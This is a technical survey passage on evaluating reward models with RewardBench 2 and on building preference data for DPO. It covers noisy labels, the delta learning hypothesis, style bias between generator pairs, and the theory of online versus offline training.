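*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of the RewardBench test for reward models. Most items have one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing scores 25% on these instead of 50%. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased requests from real users. Reward models typically score about 20 points lower than on the original.

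Malik and colleagues also used the test to compare datasets. Starting from the same model, they trained reward models on the Tülu 3 mixture, on 80,000 pairs collected by the company Skywork, and on both together. The table gives their best results for each dataset with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the starting model.

| Skill | Prompts | What makes an answer good | Tülu 3 data | Skywork data | Both |
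|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It has no factual errors | 75.4 | 62.5 | 74.3 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | It obeys an exact rule | 45.0 | 38.1 | 44.4 |
| Mathematics | 183 | It reaches the correct result | 63.9 | 66.7 | 61.7 |
| Safety | 450 | It declines an improper request | 86.7 | 92.0 | 89.6 |
| Focus | 495 | It addresses the question asked | 76.2 | 92.3 | 90.7 |
| Ties | 102 | It is one of several correct answers | 69.1 | 71.1 | 76.4 |
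| Average | | | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 |

The two datasets have almost the same average but different strengths. Malik and colleagues repeated the comparison with four other starting models of similar size. The Tülu 3 data always gave better results on factuality, by 8.5 to 12.9 points, while the Skywork data always gave better results on focus, by 7.4 to 22.4 points, and on safety, by 5.2 to 9.1 points. This consistency suggests that the data caused the differences.

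In mathematics, the starting model mattered more. With both datasets combined, a reward model built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 71.6, ten points more than the one built on Llama. A low mathematics score therefore doesn't prove that a dataset has too little mathematics. Developers can use the test to compare datasets only if they keep the starting model the same.

Every safety item in RewardBench 2 pairs one answer that declines the request with three that comply, so a reward model that always preferred refusals would score 100%. A model with a high safety score could therefore be one that also favors refusing harmless requests, a weakness that RM-Bench avoids.

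Training data can also overlap with the test. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that Skywork removed 4,957 pairs from its dataset because they overlapped with prompts in the original RewardBench. The scores of reward models trained on the earlier version therefore overstated how well those models would do on new prompts.

Newer tests cover skills that RewardBench 2 leaves out. IBM's *ToolRM* (2025) introduced FC-RewardBench, which has 1,500 items that each pair a correct call to an outside program with an incorrect one. A different paper, also called *ToolRM* (2025), found the incorrect calls too easy for strong reward models to spot and built a harder version with longer conversations. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can judge long research reports. Researchers still use the general tests, however. *RM-OPD* (2026) used both versions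 of RewardBench and six other collections, including one specifically for code.

### How well the scores predict a trained model's results

A reward model's test score is a good guide to how well it picks between finished answers. Malik and colleagues had one model write 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests, then used each of 113 reward models to pick the best one. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with how well their chosen answers did on the seven tests. Scores on the mathematics section predicted results in mathematics and coding especially well. Predictions were weaker for IFEval, which tests how well a model follows exact instructions.

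The scores predicted much less when the reward models were used in training. Malik and colleagues trained the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B with 17 different reward models, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that adjusts a model to earn higher rewards. The model averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training. The table groups the results by how closely each reward model matched the model being trained.

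| Reward model | Score on RewardBench 2 | Trained model's average |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu-based, trained on Tülu 3 data or both datasets (nine models) | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tülu-based, trained on Tülu 3 data with labels deliberately reversed (three models) | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tülu-based, trained on Skywork data only (two models) | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama-Instruct-based (three models) | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 |

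Reward models with very low scores gave poor results, but above a score of about 50, higher scores made almost no difference. The reward models with the highest scores produced some of the smallest improvements, because they came from a different starting model. Reward models trained only on Skywork data also did worse, which Malik and colleagues attribute to its prompts not matching those used for PPO. A dataset can therefore cover a skill well on a general test and still be a poor fit for a particular training run.

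*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* found that, among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after training. The evidence is even more indirect for DPO, which never uses the reward model that a developer would train for the test. Scores by skill can still reveal weaknesses in a dataset, but they are a poor predictor of how much a model will improve.

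### Whether the pairs carry a usable difference

A category count gives every pair the same weight, even if its answers are equally good or its label is wrong. Djuhera and colleagues looked for such pairs with FsfairX, a reward model with 8 billion parameters. FsfairX scored the chosen answer above the rejected one in only 70% to 80% of pairs in the Tülu 3 mixture, the ORPO mix, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. Agreement was higher for Code-Preference-Pairs, probably because inserted bugs are easier to recognize than a slightly worse explanation. In HelpSteer2, most score differences were close to zero, which suggests that many of its pairs are near ties.

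Counting the pairs in each category does not reveal wrong labels. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 coding pairs, each with a working program and a broken one, and 250 of them mark the broken program as chosen. The count for coding is still 1,000, the same as if every label were right.

At the start of DPO, every pair has equal influence, so the 250 reversed pairs cancel out 250 correct ones. The remaining push towards working code is only half as strong as it would be with clean labels. As the model learns to prefer working code, the correct pairs lose influence and the reversed ones gain it. The two sides balance when the model gives the working program a 75% chance of winning, because 750 × 0.25 = 250 × 0.75. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) gives the general formula for the margin at this point:

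margin = log(q / (1 − q)),

where q is the share of labels that favour the better answer. With q at 0.75, the margin stops at about 1.1. If every label were right, the loss would keep pushing it higher. The calculation assumes that the model cannot tell which pairs have reversed labels.

The errors do more damage when they are concentrated in one skill. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 pairs are about debugging and contain all 250 reversed labels. Only 150 debugging pairs are then correct, and the margin for debugging is log(150/250), or about −0.5. The dataset trains the model to prefer broken programs when it debugs, although 75% of all the labels are right. Real errors cluster to some extent. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that people and models disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts.

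*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) ran a similar test on real data, replacing half of the training labels with random ones. Since a random label is right about half the time, roughly a quarter of the labels were then wrong. The reward model's average score on RewardBench fell from 84.3% to 75.7%. Its safety score stayed above 74% at every noise level except fully random labels, perhaps because a refusal is so easy to tell apart from a harmful answer.

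A developer can look for wrong labels by flagging pairs where a reward model disagrees with the label, but the reward model's own mistakes cause some correct labels to be flagged too. Suppose that 250 of 1,000 labels are reversed, and that the reward model scores the working program higher in 80% of pairs, with errors independent of the label errors. It agrees with 600 of the 750 correct labels and 50 of the 250 reversed ones, so overall agreement is 65%. Of the 350 flagged pairs, 150 have correct labels. Removing all 350 leaves 650 pairs and raises the share of correct labels from 75% to 92%.

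When Djuhera and colleagues removed the pairs on which FsfairX disagreed with the label, average scores across 14 tests rose by 0.5 to 1.5 points for each of the five datasets, with both Llama and Qwen. This suggests that the disagreements identified some bad pairs, but it does not mean that 20% to 30% of the labels were wrong. Agreement would also be 75% if every label were right and the reward model were wrong a quarter of the time.

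The reward model and the original judge may also make the same mistakes, which would inflate their agreement. FsfairX was trained partly on UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, and GPT-4o supplied most of the labels for the Tülu 3 mixture. If all three favour long, confident answers, they will wrongly agree on the longer answer in some pairs, and the filter will keep those pairs. Djuhera and colleagues tried a second reward model on two of the datasets and found a similar overall spread of score differences. This is reassuring, but two models can produce similar spreads while disagreeing about which pairs are mislabelled.

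They also found that the chosen answers to better-written prompts had higher rewards, and took this as evidence that poor prompts lead to poor preference training. This evidence is weak because training a reward model on pairs fixes only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so rewards for different prompts may not be comparable. The rejected answers' rewards also rose with prompt quality, so the chosen answers' higher rewards do not show that the pairs had a clearer difference to learn from.

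Developers can avoid much of this uncertainty for code and mathematics by running the programs or checking the results. For other categories, they can ask people to review a sample. If reviewers checked 200 random pairs from a category and found 75% of the labels correct, the true figure would probably be within about six points of 75%. But reviewers are also an imperfect standard for open-ended requests. Djuhera and colleagues cite agreement of only 59% to 68% between people and UltraFeedback's labels, so some UltraFeedback pairs may have no clearly better answer.

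## What the difference between the two answers teaches

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed that a model can improve by training on preference pairs in which both answers are worse than what it already writes, as long as the chosen answer is better than the rejected one. They call this gap in quality the delta. If they are right, developers don't need a stronger model to write the chosen answers. Other researchers have found that the quality of the chosen answer matters more than the gap, or that much of the gap between two models is a difference in style.

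### Learning from answers weaker than the model's own

The hypothesis is that, for some ordinary pairs, preference training takes the model beyond the quality of the chosen answer, even though that answer is no better than what the model can already produce. SFT on such an answer would therefore harm the model or at best leave it unchanged. The hypothesis does not claim that every gap between the two answers produces this gain.

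Geng and colleagues first tested this by counting the bold section headings in an answer. When they asked Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small model from Meta, to include bold sections, it produced 5.9 on average. They then trained it on about 16,000 examples with a fixed number of sections.

| Training | Sections in chosen answer | Sections in rejected answer | Sections after training |
|---|---|---|---|
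| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

SFT on answers with three sections lowered the number of sections in the model's answers. DPO with three-section answers preferred over two-section answers raised it to 81.1, although no training answer had more than three. Reversing the preference lowered the number, and pairs with equal numbers of sections barely changed it, so the increase came from the difference between the answers and not from DPO in general.

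The result also shows that training on preference pairs can go too far, since the trained model put nearly every word in bold. The pairs showed that more sections were better, but not how many were enough. SFT on examples with nine sections also produced more sections than the examples had, though by much less.

For a more realistic test, Geng and colleagues removed the stronger models' answers from UltraFeedback, including GPT-4's. The best remaining model, Vicuna 33B, had a slightly lower Chatbot Arena rating than Llama 3.2 3B and a much lower one than Llama 3.1 8B. SFT on the chosen answers cut the 8B model's average on eight tests from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.5. For the 3B model, SFT lowered the average from 57.8 to 54.0 and DPO raised it to 59.0. The test still relied on a stronger model for its preference labels, which came from GPT-4.

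Another experiment removed the judge as well. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the chosen answers to 50,000 prompts, and the smaller Llama 3.2 3B wrote the rejected ones. Training the 8B model to prefer its own answers raised its average score from 63.9 to 64.3, while SFT on those answers lowered it to 62.7 and training on reversed pairs lowered it to 63.2. A gain of 0.4 points is weak evidence by itself, but all three results are consistent with the model learning from the difference between the two answers.

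### Matching Tülu 3 with two small models

GPT-4o's ratings for the Tülu 3 preference data cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the SFT model but replaced the 22 generator models with two. They used Qwen 2.5 3B's answer as the chosen one and Qwen 2.5 1.5B's as the rejected one in every pair, without checking which was better. GPT-4o rated the new chosen answers 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.44 for the originals.

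The table gives average scores on eleven tests for this recipe, two variants and the original data.

| Preference data | Average of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (Tülu 3 8B after SFT) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | Various models | 63.0 |

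The best small-model recipe matched the original data. Its 0.4-point lead means little because Geng and colleagues reported the best of five random seeds for it, following Tülu 3's practice. They repeated the comparison with the SFT version of Olmo 2 7B. The small-model pairs raised its average from 50.0 to 55.0, and the original Olmo 2 preference data raised it to 54.8.

However, Qwen 2.5 3B scored 63.1 on MATH, about twice the starting model's 31.2, so good chosen answers may partly explain the trained model's rise to 42.6. Qwen 2.5 1.5B gives clearer evidence because it scored well below the starting model on GSM8K (66.2 against 76.0) and IFEval (44.2 against 71.3). Training the starting model with Qwen 2.5 1.5B's answers as the chosen ones still raised its scores to 79.8 and 72.5.

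In one pair from the best dataset, a pupil brings 30 cupcakes to a class with 24 children present, a teacher and an aide, and the prompt asks how many are left after everyone gets one. The 3B model subtracts 26 and answers 4. The 1.5B model leaves out the two adults and answers 6. In other pairs, the larger model's answer has more detail or includes its working, but Geng and colleagues found no single way in which it was always better.

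The size rule gives noisy labels. They matched GPT-4o's labels on 80.5% of the pairs, but training on either set gave similar average scores, 63.4 with the size rule and 62.9 with GPT-4o. On some skills, though, the smaller model is better. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 57.6 on resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), while the 1.5B model scored 71.1. After training on pairs of their answers, the Tülu model's score fell from 90.1 to 74.7.

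The model may have learned this weakness from the pairs, as Geng and colleagues suggest, but the pairs cannot fully explain it. Training on the Llama pairs also lowered resistance, to 82.0, even though Llama 3.2 3B was more resistant than the 1B model. The original Tülu 3 data lowered it to 79.1, so the shared prompts may be partly responsible, as Geng and colleagues also suspect.

### Why two weak teachers can help a stronger student

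Geng and colleagues proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple method of sorting inputs into two classes. Each input is a list of random numbers, and a hidden direction θ* determines its correct class. A model is also a direction, and its error rate is its angle from θ* divided by 180°. A student that is right 80% of the time is 36° away from θ*, and two teachers that are right 70% and 60% of the time are 54° and 72° away.

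1. Both teachers label each input, and the student learns to prefer the better teacher's label to the worse teacher's.
2. When the teachers agree, the two parts of the update cancel. Only their disagreements move the student.
3. Over many inputs, the average update is proportional to the better teacher's direction minus the worse teacher's.
4. The part of this difference that lies along θ* is cos 54° − cos 72°, or about 0.59 − 0.31 = 0.28. It is positive because the better teacher is closer to θ*, even though both teachers are further away than the student.
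5. The rest of the difference comes from the teachers' errors. If these are random and the inputs have thousands of dimensions, they are nearly at right angles to the student's own errors and seldom make them worse.

Imitating the 70% teacher would instead pull the student from 36° towards 54°. With the preference update, the student starts to improve when

(a⁺ − a⁻)(1 − a₀²) > a₀n.

Here a⁺, a⁻ and a₀ are the cosines of the angles for the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student, and n measures how far the difference between the teachers reinforces the student's errors. The left side, about 0.10 in the example, grows with the gap between the teachers and shrinks as the student gets better. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of randomly drawn teacher pairs with these accuracies would improve the student. Training must also stop in time, because the student eventually learns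 the teachers' errors.

The assumption about random errors is doubtful for language models. Two models from one family may share misconceptions with the student because all three learned from much the same text. The two models may also differ in habits that have little to do with quality.

### How wide the gap should be

The seven Qwen 2.5 models, which range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, can form 21 pairs of a larger and a smaller model. Geng and colleagues trained the Tülu 3 SFT model on answers from each pair, using 100,000 prompts, and had GPT-4o rate samples of the answers from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average gap between the two models' ratings widened to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data fitted the same curve.

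These gaps are averages, so a single pair may have no gap or a reversed one. *Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separates the gap between generator models from the gap within each pair and extends the method to reasoning models.

The quality of the chosen answers also mattered, up to a point. SFT helped only when the answers came from a model stronger than the starting model, and it helped more as that model got stronger. DPO could help whichever model wrote the chosen answers, but the gains were smaller with the 1.5B model, the only one far weaker than the starting model. Once the model writing the chosen answers was about as good as the starting model, using a stronger one added little to DPO's gains. DPO with chosen answers from the 3B model beat SFT on answers from the 72B model.

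Training on two of the datasets, which paired the 72B model's answers with those of the 32B or 14B model, lowered the SFT model's scores. Both the chosen and the rejected answers became less likely during training. Geng and colleagues suggest that this is especially damaging when both answers are much better than the model's own, because training then makes good behaviour less likely.

### The case for better chosen answers

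Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, started from the same Tülu 3 SFT model and concluded that the quality of the chosen answer matters most. They derived the model that would minimize the DPO loss if the chosen and rejected answers to each prompt were drawn independently:

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · [p⁺(y|x) / p⁻(y|x)]^(1/β).

Here p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities of answer y among the chosen and the rejected answers, and π₀ is the starting model. If β is 1 and the starting model wrote the rejected answers, π₀ and p⁻ cancel, and the trained model gives each answer the same probability it has among the chosen answers. Pan and colleagues consider it "intuitively unreasonable" to expect the trained model to produce much better answers than the chosen ones.

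However, the formula does not rule that out in general. If β is 0.1 and an answer is twice as common among the chosen answers as among the rejected ones, the formula multiplies its weight by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. A model trained to this minimum could therefore favour that answer far more strongly than the chosen data do.

In their main experiment, Pan and colleagues collected five answers to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts and ranked them with a reward model. They then varied one answer in each preference pair while keeping the other fixed. The last column averages scores on MMLU (general knowledge), IFEval, TruthfulQA and GSM8K.

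| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of four other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 12.7 | 65.0 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 68.3 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 68.6 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 70.4 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 71.2 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 69.9 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 69.9 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 69.1 |

On AlpacaEval, improving the chosen answer from low to best added 10.7 points, while worsening the rejected answer from high to worst added only 2.9. On the other four tests, the same changes added 2.9 and about 2.1 points, respectively. Improving the chosen answer also widens the gap between the two answers, so part of its advantage in the table comes from that gap.

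In another experiment, Pan and colleagues separated the effect of the chosen answers' quality from the effect of the gap between chosen and rejected answers. They first kept the same chosen answers and changed the rejected ones, which widened the average gap from 1.9 to 3.5 reward points in one comparison and from 1.3 to 4.5 in another. AlpacaEval scores rose by 1.4 and 0.8 points, respectively. Improving the chosen answers while keeping the gap nearly constant raised AlpacaEval scores by 7.1 to 8.7 points and scores on MMLU, IFEval and GSM8K by 0.7 to 3.1 points.

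They also tested a setting in which DPO should behave much like SFT. The chosen answers stayed fixed while the model in training kept generating new rejected answers. On the UltraFeedback prompts, this scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval, compared with 35.8 for SFT on the chosen answers alone. In Geng's recipe, by contrast, a weaker outside model writes the rejected answers, and training on the pairs can move the model in the opposite direction from SFT.

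### How far the two findings agree

Geng's minimum quality for chosen answers explains some of the disagreement. UltraFeedback's answers come partly from models as weak as Alpaca 7B, so many of Pan's low-quality chosen answers were probably worse than the Tülu model could write. Under both accounts, replacing them with better ones should help. Pan and colleagues also used 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant 2, a public collection of conversations. On those prompts, training on pairs with a low-quality answer chosen over the worst one lowered the average on the four other tests from 65.0 to 63.1, as one would expect if the chosen answers were too weak.

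Pan's gaps may also have been wide enough already. If the reward scores follow the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 1.3 points means the better answer would win about 79% of the time. Geng's results suggest that widening a gap that is already sufficient adds little, as Pan and colleagues found. The two papers measured quality on different scales, so nobody can say exactly where Pan's datasets would fall on Geng's curve.

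The AlpacaEval results are harder to reconcile. When the chosen answers improved from high to best, the UltraFeedback average on the other four tests rose by only 0.8 points, but AlpacaEval rose by 5.6. If both levels are above Geng's minimum, improving the chosen answers still raises chat ratings after other skills have nearly stopped improving. This effect would be hard to see in Geng's main measure because AlpacaEval is only one of the eleven tests it averages.

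### How Olmo 3 widened the gap

When the Olmo 3 team updated its older preference data, it replaced the GPT-4o judge with GPT-4.1 and brought in newer generator models, expecting better results. The average score on nine tests did not improve. *Olmo 3* suggests that nearly all the new generators were so capable that the chosen and rejected answers no longer differed in a useful way.

The team then added weak models to the pool and used the worst answer as the rejected one. The table shows the average score and the results for three of the nine tests, including BigBenchHard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

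| Preference data | Average | AlpacaEval 2 | BigBenchHard | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (7B model after SFT) | 51.9 | 23.8 | 47.7 | 83.2 |
| Older Olmo 2 data | 55.5 | 35.2 | 55.6 | 84.5 |
| Newer judge and generators | 55.4 | 47.5 | 51.2 | 80.8 |
| With weak models added | 56.3 | 44.4 | 50.4 | 81.9 |
| With the worst answer rejected as well | 57.4 | 47.0 | 53.6 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B, no judge | 57.6 | 46.1 | 49.5 | 78.6 |
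| Judged and unjudged pairs combined | 60.4 | 49.8 | 66.9 | 83.0 |

The one large benefit of the newer generators was a 12.3-point gain on AlpacaEval, but lower scores on other tests offset it. The gain fits Pan's finding that improving the chosen answers raises chat ratings. The two changes that widened the gap between the two answers then raised the average by two points but slightly lowered the AlpacaEval score. This supports Geng's view that contrast matters for other skills, although each change added only about a point and was tested on a single development model.

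Unjudged pairs from two Qwen3 models did about as well as the improved judged pairs, and combining the two sources, as Dolci Instruct DPO does, worked better than either alone. However, about 70% of the combined data's advantage over the unjudged pairs came from one benchmark, BigBenchHard. Geng and Lambert note that the developers of SmolLM3, another open model, arrived at a similar way of building preference data.

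### When the same two models write every pair

If one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected answer, any habit that distinguishes them also predicts the label. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give a formula for this. If a feature such as bullet points appears in a share p⁺ of the chosen answers and p⁻ of the rejected ones, and the models write independently, the feature alone identifies the chosen answer with accuracy

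1/2 + |p⁺ − p⁻| / 2.

If the larger model uses bullet points in 70% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, a rule that looks only for bullet points identifies the chosen answer 70% of the time. More data doesn't help, because every new pair has the same bias. With a varied pool of models, one that often uses bullet points sometimes writes the chosen answer and sometimes the rejected one, so some of the bias cancels. The bias remains if the better models in the pool all use bullet points often.

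Curci and colleagues took the preference data for Olmo 2 1B, which came from many models and a judge, and replaced the answers with ones from just two models, one larger and one smaller. Training on the original data raised the SFT model's average score on four tests by 4.8 points, while training on the replacements lowered it by 0.14 points, averaged over several such pairs. Other models of up to 8 billion parameters also gained less from single-pair data.

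Style alone was often enough to tell the two generators in a pair apart. On school-level mathematics problems, a simple classifier was given each answer's formatting, such as bold text and hash marks, but not its length or content. It ranked a random chosen answer above a random rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of generators and 100% of the time for another. The language models also learned to order the single-pair data correctly more often than the original data, but their test results did not improve to match. Curci and colleagues did not remove the style differences and retrain, so the evidence that style caused the poor results is indirect.

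Curci's results conflict with Geng's success on Olmo 2 7B, and the reason is unclear. The trained models, generators and tuning all differed. Length bias may also have contributed, because the chosen answers in Geng's best dataset were slightly shorter than the rejected ones on average, while the chosen answer was longer in about 82% of the pairs from Curci's Qwen3 models. The sycophancy that Blank and colleagues found also came from pairs with two fixed generators.

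Using more generators helped somewhat. Curci and colleagues sorted nine models into three levels by their test scores, drew the two answers from different levels, and marked the higher-level model's answer as chosen. Compared with the average single pair of generators, this improved the average result for three of the four models they trained. For Gemma 2 2B, the gain from preference training grew from 0.8 to 2.0 points. The results were still well below those from the judged data.

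Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, found that mixing data from several generator pairs can work less well than using the best pair alone. They trained Qwen3 8B on answers to mathematics questions from three pairs of weaker models, including one in which Llama 3.2 3B's answers were preferred over Llama 3.2 1B's. The best single pair raised the model's average on four tests by 4.7 points. Training on all the pairs together did worse than training on the best pair, and training on them one after another left the model below its starting point. This is compatible with Curci's result, because Curci compared a mixture with the average single pair, not the best one.

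Sun and colleagues got a larger gain by training a separate adapter, a small set of additional weights, on data from each pair of generators and then merging the three adapters. The merged model gained 6.8 points, although all the generators were weaker than the model being trained.

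## Answers the data never compare

Training on a preference pair can also make answers outside the pair more likely, and the DPO loss doesn't depend on which ones. Developers can reduce this problem by having the model write new answers during training and comparing them. This takes far more resources than reusing a fixed dataset, and it doesn't help every model.

### Three answers and one comparison

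Suppose the starting model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The dataset compares only A with B and marks A as chosen. The DPO loss then depends only on how much more likely A has become relative to B. With β = 0.1, every model that makes A twice as likely as B has a margin of 0.1 × log 2, or 0.069, and a loss of 0.659.

| Model | A | B | C | DPO loss | Divergence from the start |
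|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.693 | 0 |
| C falls to 10% | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.659 | 0.09 |
| C rises to 91% | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.659 | 1.19 |
| Smallest divergence with the same loss | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.659 | 0.05 |

DPO cannot tell the last three models apart, although one of them nearly always gives an answer that nobody judged. The last column can. It shows the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of how far a model π has moved from its starting point π₀:

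D(π, π₀) = Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π₀(y)].

A developer estimates the divergence by sampling answers from the trained model and averaging their log-ratios. The model that gives C a probability of 91% mostly writes C, whose log-ratio is log(0.91/0.2), or about 1.5, so its divergence is high. A penalty on this divergence favours the model in the bottom row, which leaves C close to its original 20%. That is reasonable while nobody knows whether C is good. But if C is the best answer, the penalty keeps its probability too low, and only a comparison that includes C can correct this.

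Sampling both answers from the starting model doesn't guarantee such a comparison, because 64% of pairs won't include C. Sampling again later in training is more useful. If the model has drifted to giving C 91% of the time, a batch of 12 new answers has a 68% chance of including both C and another answer, which a judge can then compare.

### Global and local coverage

In June 2024, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turned this problem into a theory of coverage. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) had already argued that a fixed dataset was unlikely to cover enough answers for the strongest models. Song and colleagues assume that the stored answers came from the starting model. Global coverage then means that, for every model π that training might produce and every prompt and answer,

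π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ≤ C_global.

In the three-answer example, C_global is 5, because a model could raise the probability of answer C from 0.2 to 1. For real language models, C_global exceeds 10¹⁰⁰, because some answers start with probabilities below one in 10¹⁰⁰.

Local coverage requires the same kind of limit, C_local, but only for models whose average divergence from π₀ is at most some value ε. It is easier to satisfy because it does not apply to models further from π₀.

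Song and colleagues measure success by the average reward minus β times the divergence. They prove that DPO's shortfall from the best possible result is at most proportional to C_global × √e, where e is the average squared error, on the starting model's answers, of the rewards implied by DPO's log-ratios. For reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own samples, the shortfall is at most proportional to C_local × √e, where e is instead the reward model's error. This guarantee therefore requires global coverage for DPO but only local coverage for reinforcement learning.

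The proof that local coverage is not enough for DPO also uses three answers, but this time the starting model never gives C.

1. Suppose DPO's implied rewards for A and B are each too low by 0.01. This is a tiny error on the answers in the data.
2. With β = 0.1, the error multiplies the ideal probabilities of A and B by e^(−0.1), or about 0.905.
3. The ideal probabilities of A and B add up to 1, so the new ones add up to 0.905.
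4. The remaining 9.5% must go to C.
5. C started at zero, so the divergence is infinite and the result is as bad as possible.

Reinforcement learning avoids this because it measures the penalty on the model's own samples, which would include C. The proof for reinforcement learning also assumes that the reward model's scores have an upper limit, R, which developers usually ensure by clipping or rescaling the scores.

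The advantage is smaller than it may seem. The theorem requires local coverage with ε = 2R/β, which is 20 if R is 1 and β is 0.1. A divergence of 20 would allow a model to put all its probability on an answer that had a probability of about two in a billion under the starting model. The proof about DPO shows that a bad model with a small error exists, but not that ordinary training would find it.

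Even global coverage may not be enough. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example in which DPO has unlimited data but the model cannot represent every possible set of probabilities. DPO may then improve the model, make it worse or leave it unchanged, depending on how often the dataset compares each pair of answers. Song and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply to this example, because it assumes that DPO learns the rewards accurately on the starting model's answers.

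### Adding a penalty to DPO

Song and colleagues used their theory to design Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO). At each step, the algorithm computes the ordinary DPO loss on a batch of stored pairs. The model also writes new answers to prompts from the dataset, and the algorithm uses their log-ratios to estimate the divergence, which it penalizes. HyPO needs no judge or reward model because the new answers don't have to be ranked or scored.

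On TL;DR, a Reddit summarization task, HyPO raised a 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate from 44.4% with DPO to 50.5% and lowered the divergence from 69 to 49. Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 26.0 on AlpacaEval 2 before further training, 28.4 after DPO and 30.7 after HyPO. Its average on five knowledge and reasoning tests was almost the same after DPO (65.3) and HyPO (65.5).

HyPO still did worse than PPO at summarizing. Song and colleagues suggest that separate reward models may generalize better to new answers, which would be an advantage of reinforcement learning that their theory doesn't account for.

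### Refreshing the pairs during training

HyPO discourages the model from drifting towards unjudged answers, without having them judged. Online DPO has new answers judged during training. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a judge or reward model picks the best and worst, and DPO trains the model on that pair before it writes more.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested how often the answers need refreshing. They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and varied how many training steps passed before the latest version of the model replaced the one generating the answers. A program checked the mathematics answers, and a reward model ranked the chat answers.

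| New version writes the answers | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 47.4 | 27.3 |
| Never | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| Every 100 steps | 58.9 | – |
| Every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 |
| Every 5 steps | – | 78.7 |
| Every step | 58.7 | 83.1 |

Even the answers in the "never" row were on-policy when training began, because they came from the starting model, but they became outdated as the model changed. Occasional refreshing recovered nearly all of the benefit of refreshing at every step, and it is more efficient because many machines can write answers in parallel between updates. In chat, however, training with updates every 100 steps was too unstable to use.

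The size of the AlpacaEval gain may be unusual. The chat experiment trained on only 1,000 prompts and repeated them many times, so the starting model's answers had more time to go out of date. The reward model also gave longer answers higher scores, and answers grew during training, although this version of AlpacaEval corrects for length. With GPT-4o as the judge, the gap was smaller but still large. Models scored 38.3 when the training answers were never refreshed and 60.1 when they were refreshed at every step.

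*Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a family of open Swiss models, compares refreshed pairs with pairs written entirely by other models. The team took only the prompts from Dolci Instruct DPO. For the fixed dataset, 24 models answered each prompt, and a judge model selected the best and worst answers. For online DPO, the model in training wrote its own answers to the same prompts. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter model on IFEval and on Multi-IF, which tests whether models follow exact instructions across several turns and languages.

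| Training | IFEval | Multi-IF |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 80.2 | 74.0 |
| SFT, then DPO on fixed pairs | 80.0 | 77.2 |
| SFT, then online DPO | 86.1 | 81.4 |

One likely reason is that many of the fixed pairs penalized mistakes that the model rarely made. Three models with no more than 4 billion parameters wrote 73% of the rejected answers, and the judge scored 97% of all rejected answers near the minimum. When both answers come from the same 8-billion-parameter model, the rejected answer is one that model might give. The comparison is imperfect, though, because online DPO also used a different judge, which scored only helpfulness.

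*CroCo* (2026) reports a similar pattern in training across languages. EuroLLM 9B improved in 10 of 14 settings when it trained on its own answers. With answers from a smaller model, Aya 3B, it gained at most 1.7 points and often nothing. *CroCo* attributes this to which model wrote the answers rather than their quality, since Aya 3B improved in 11 of 14 settings when it trained on its own answers.

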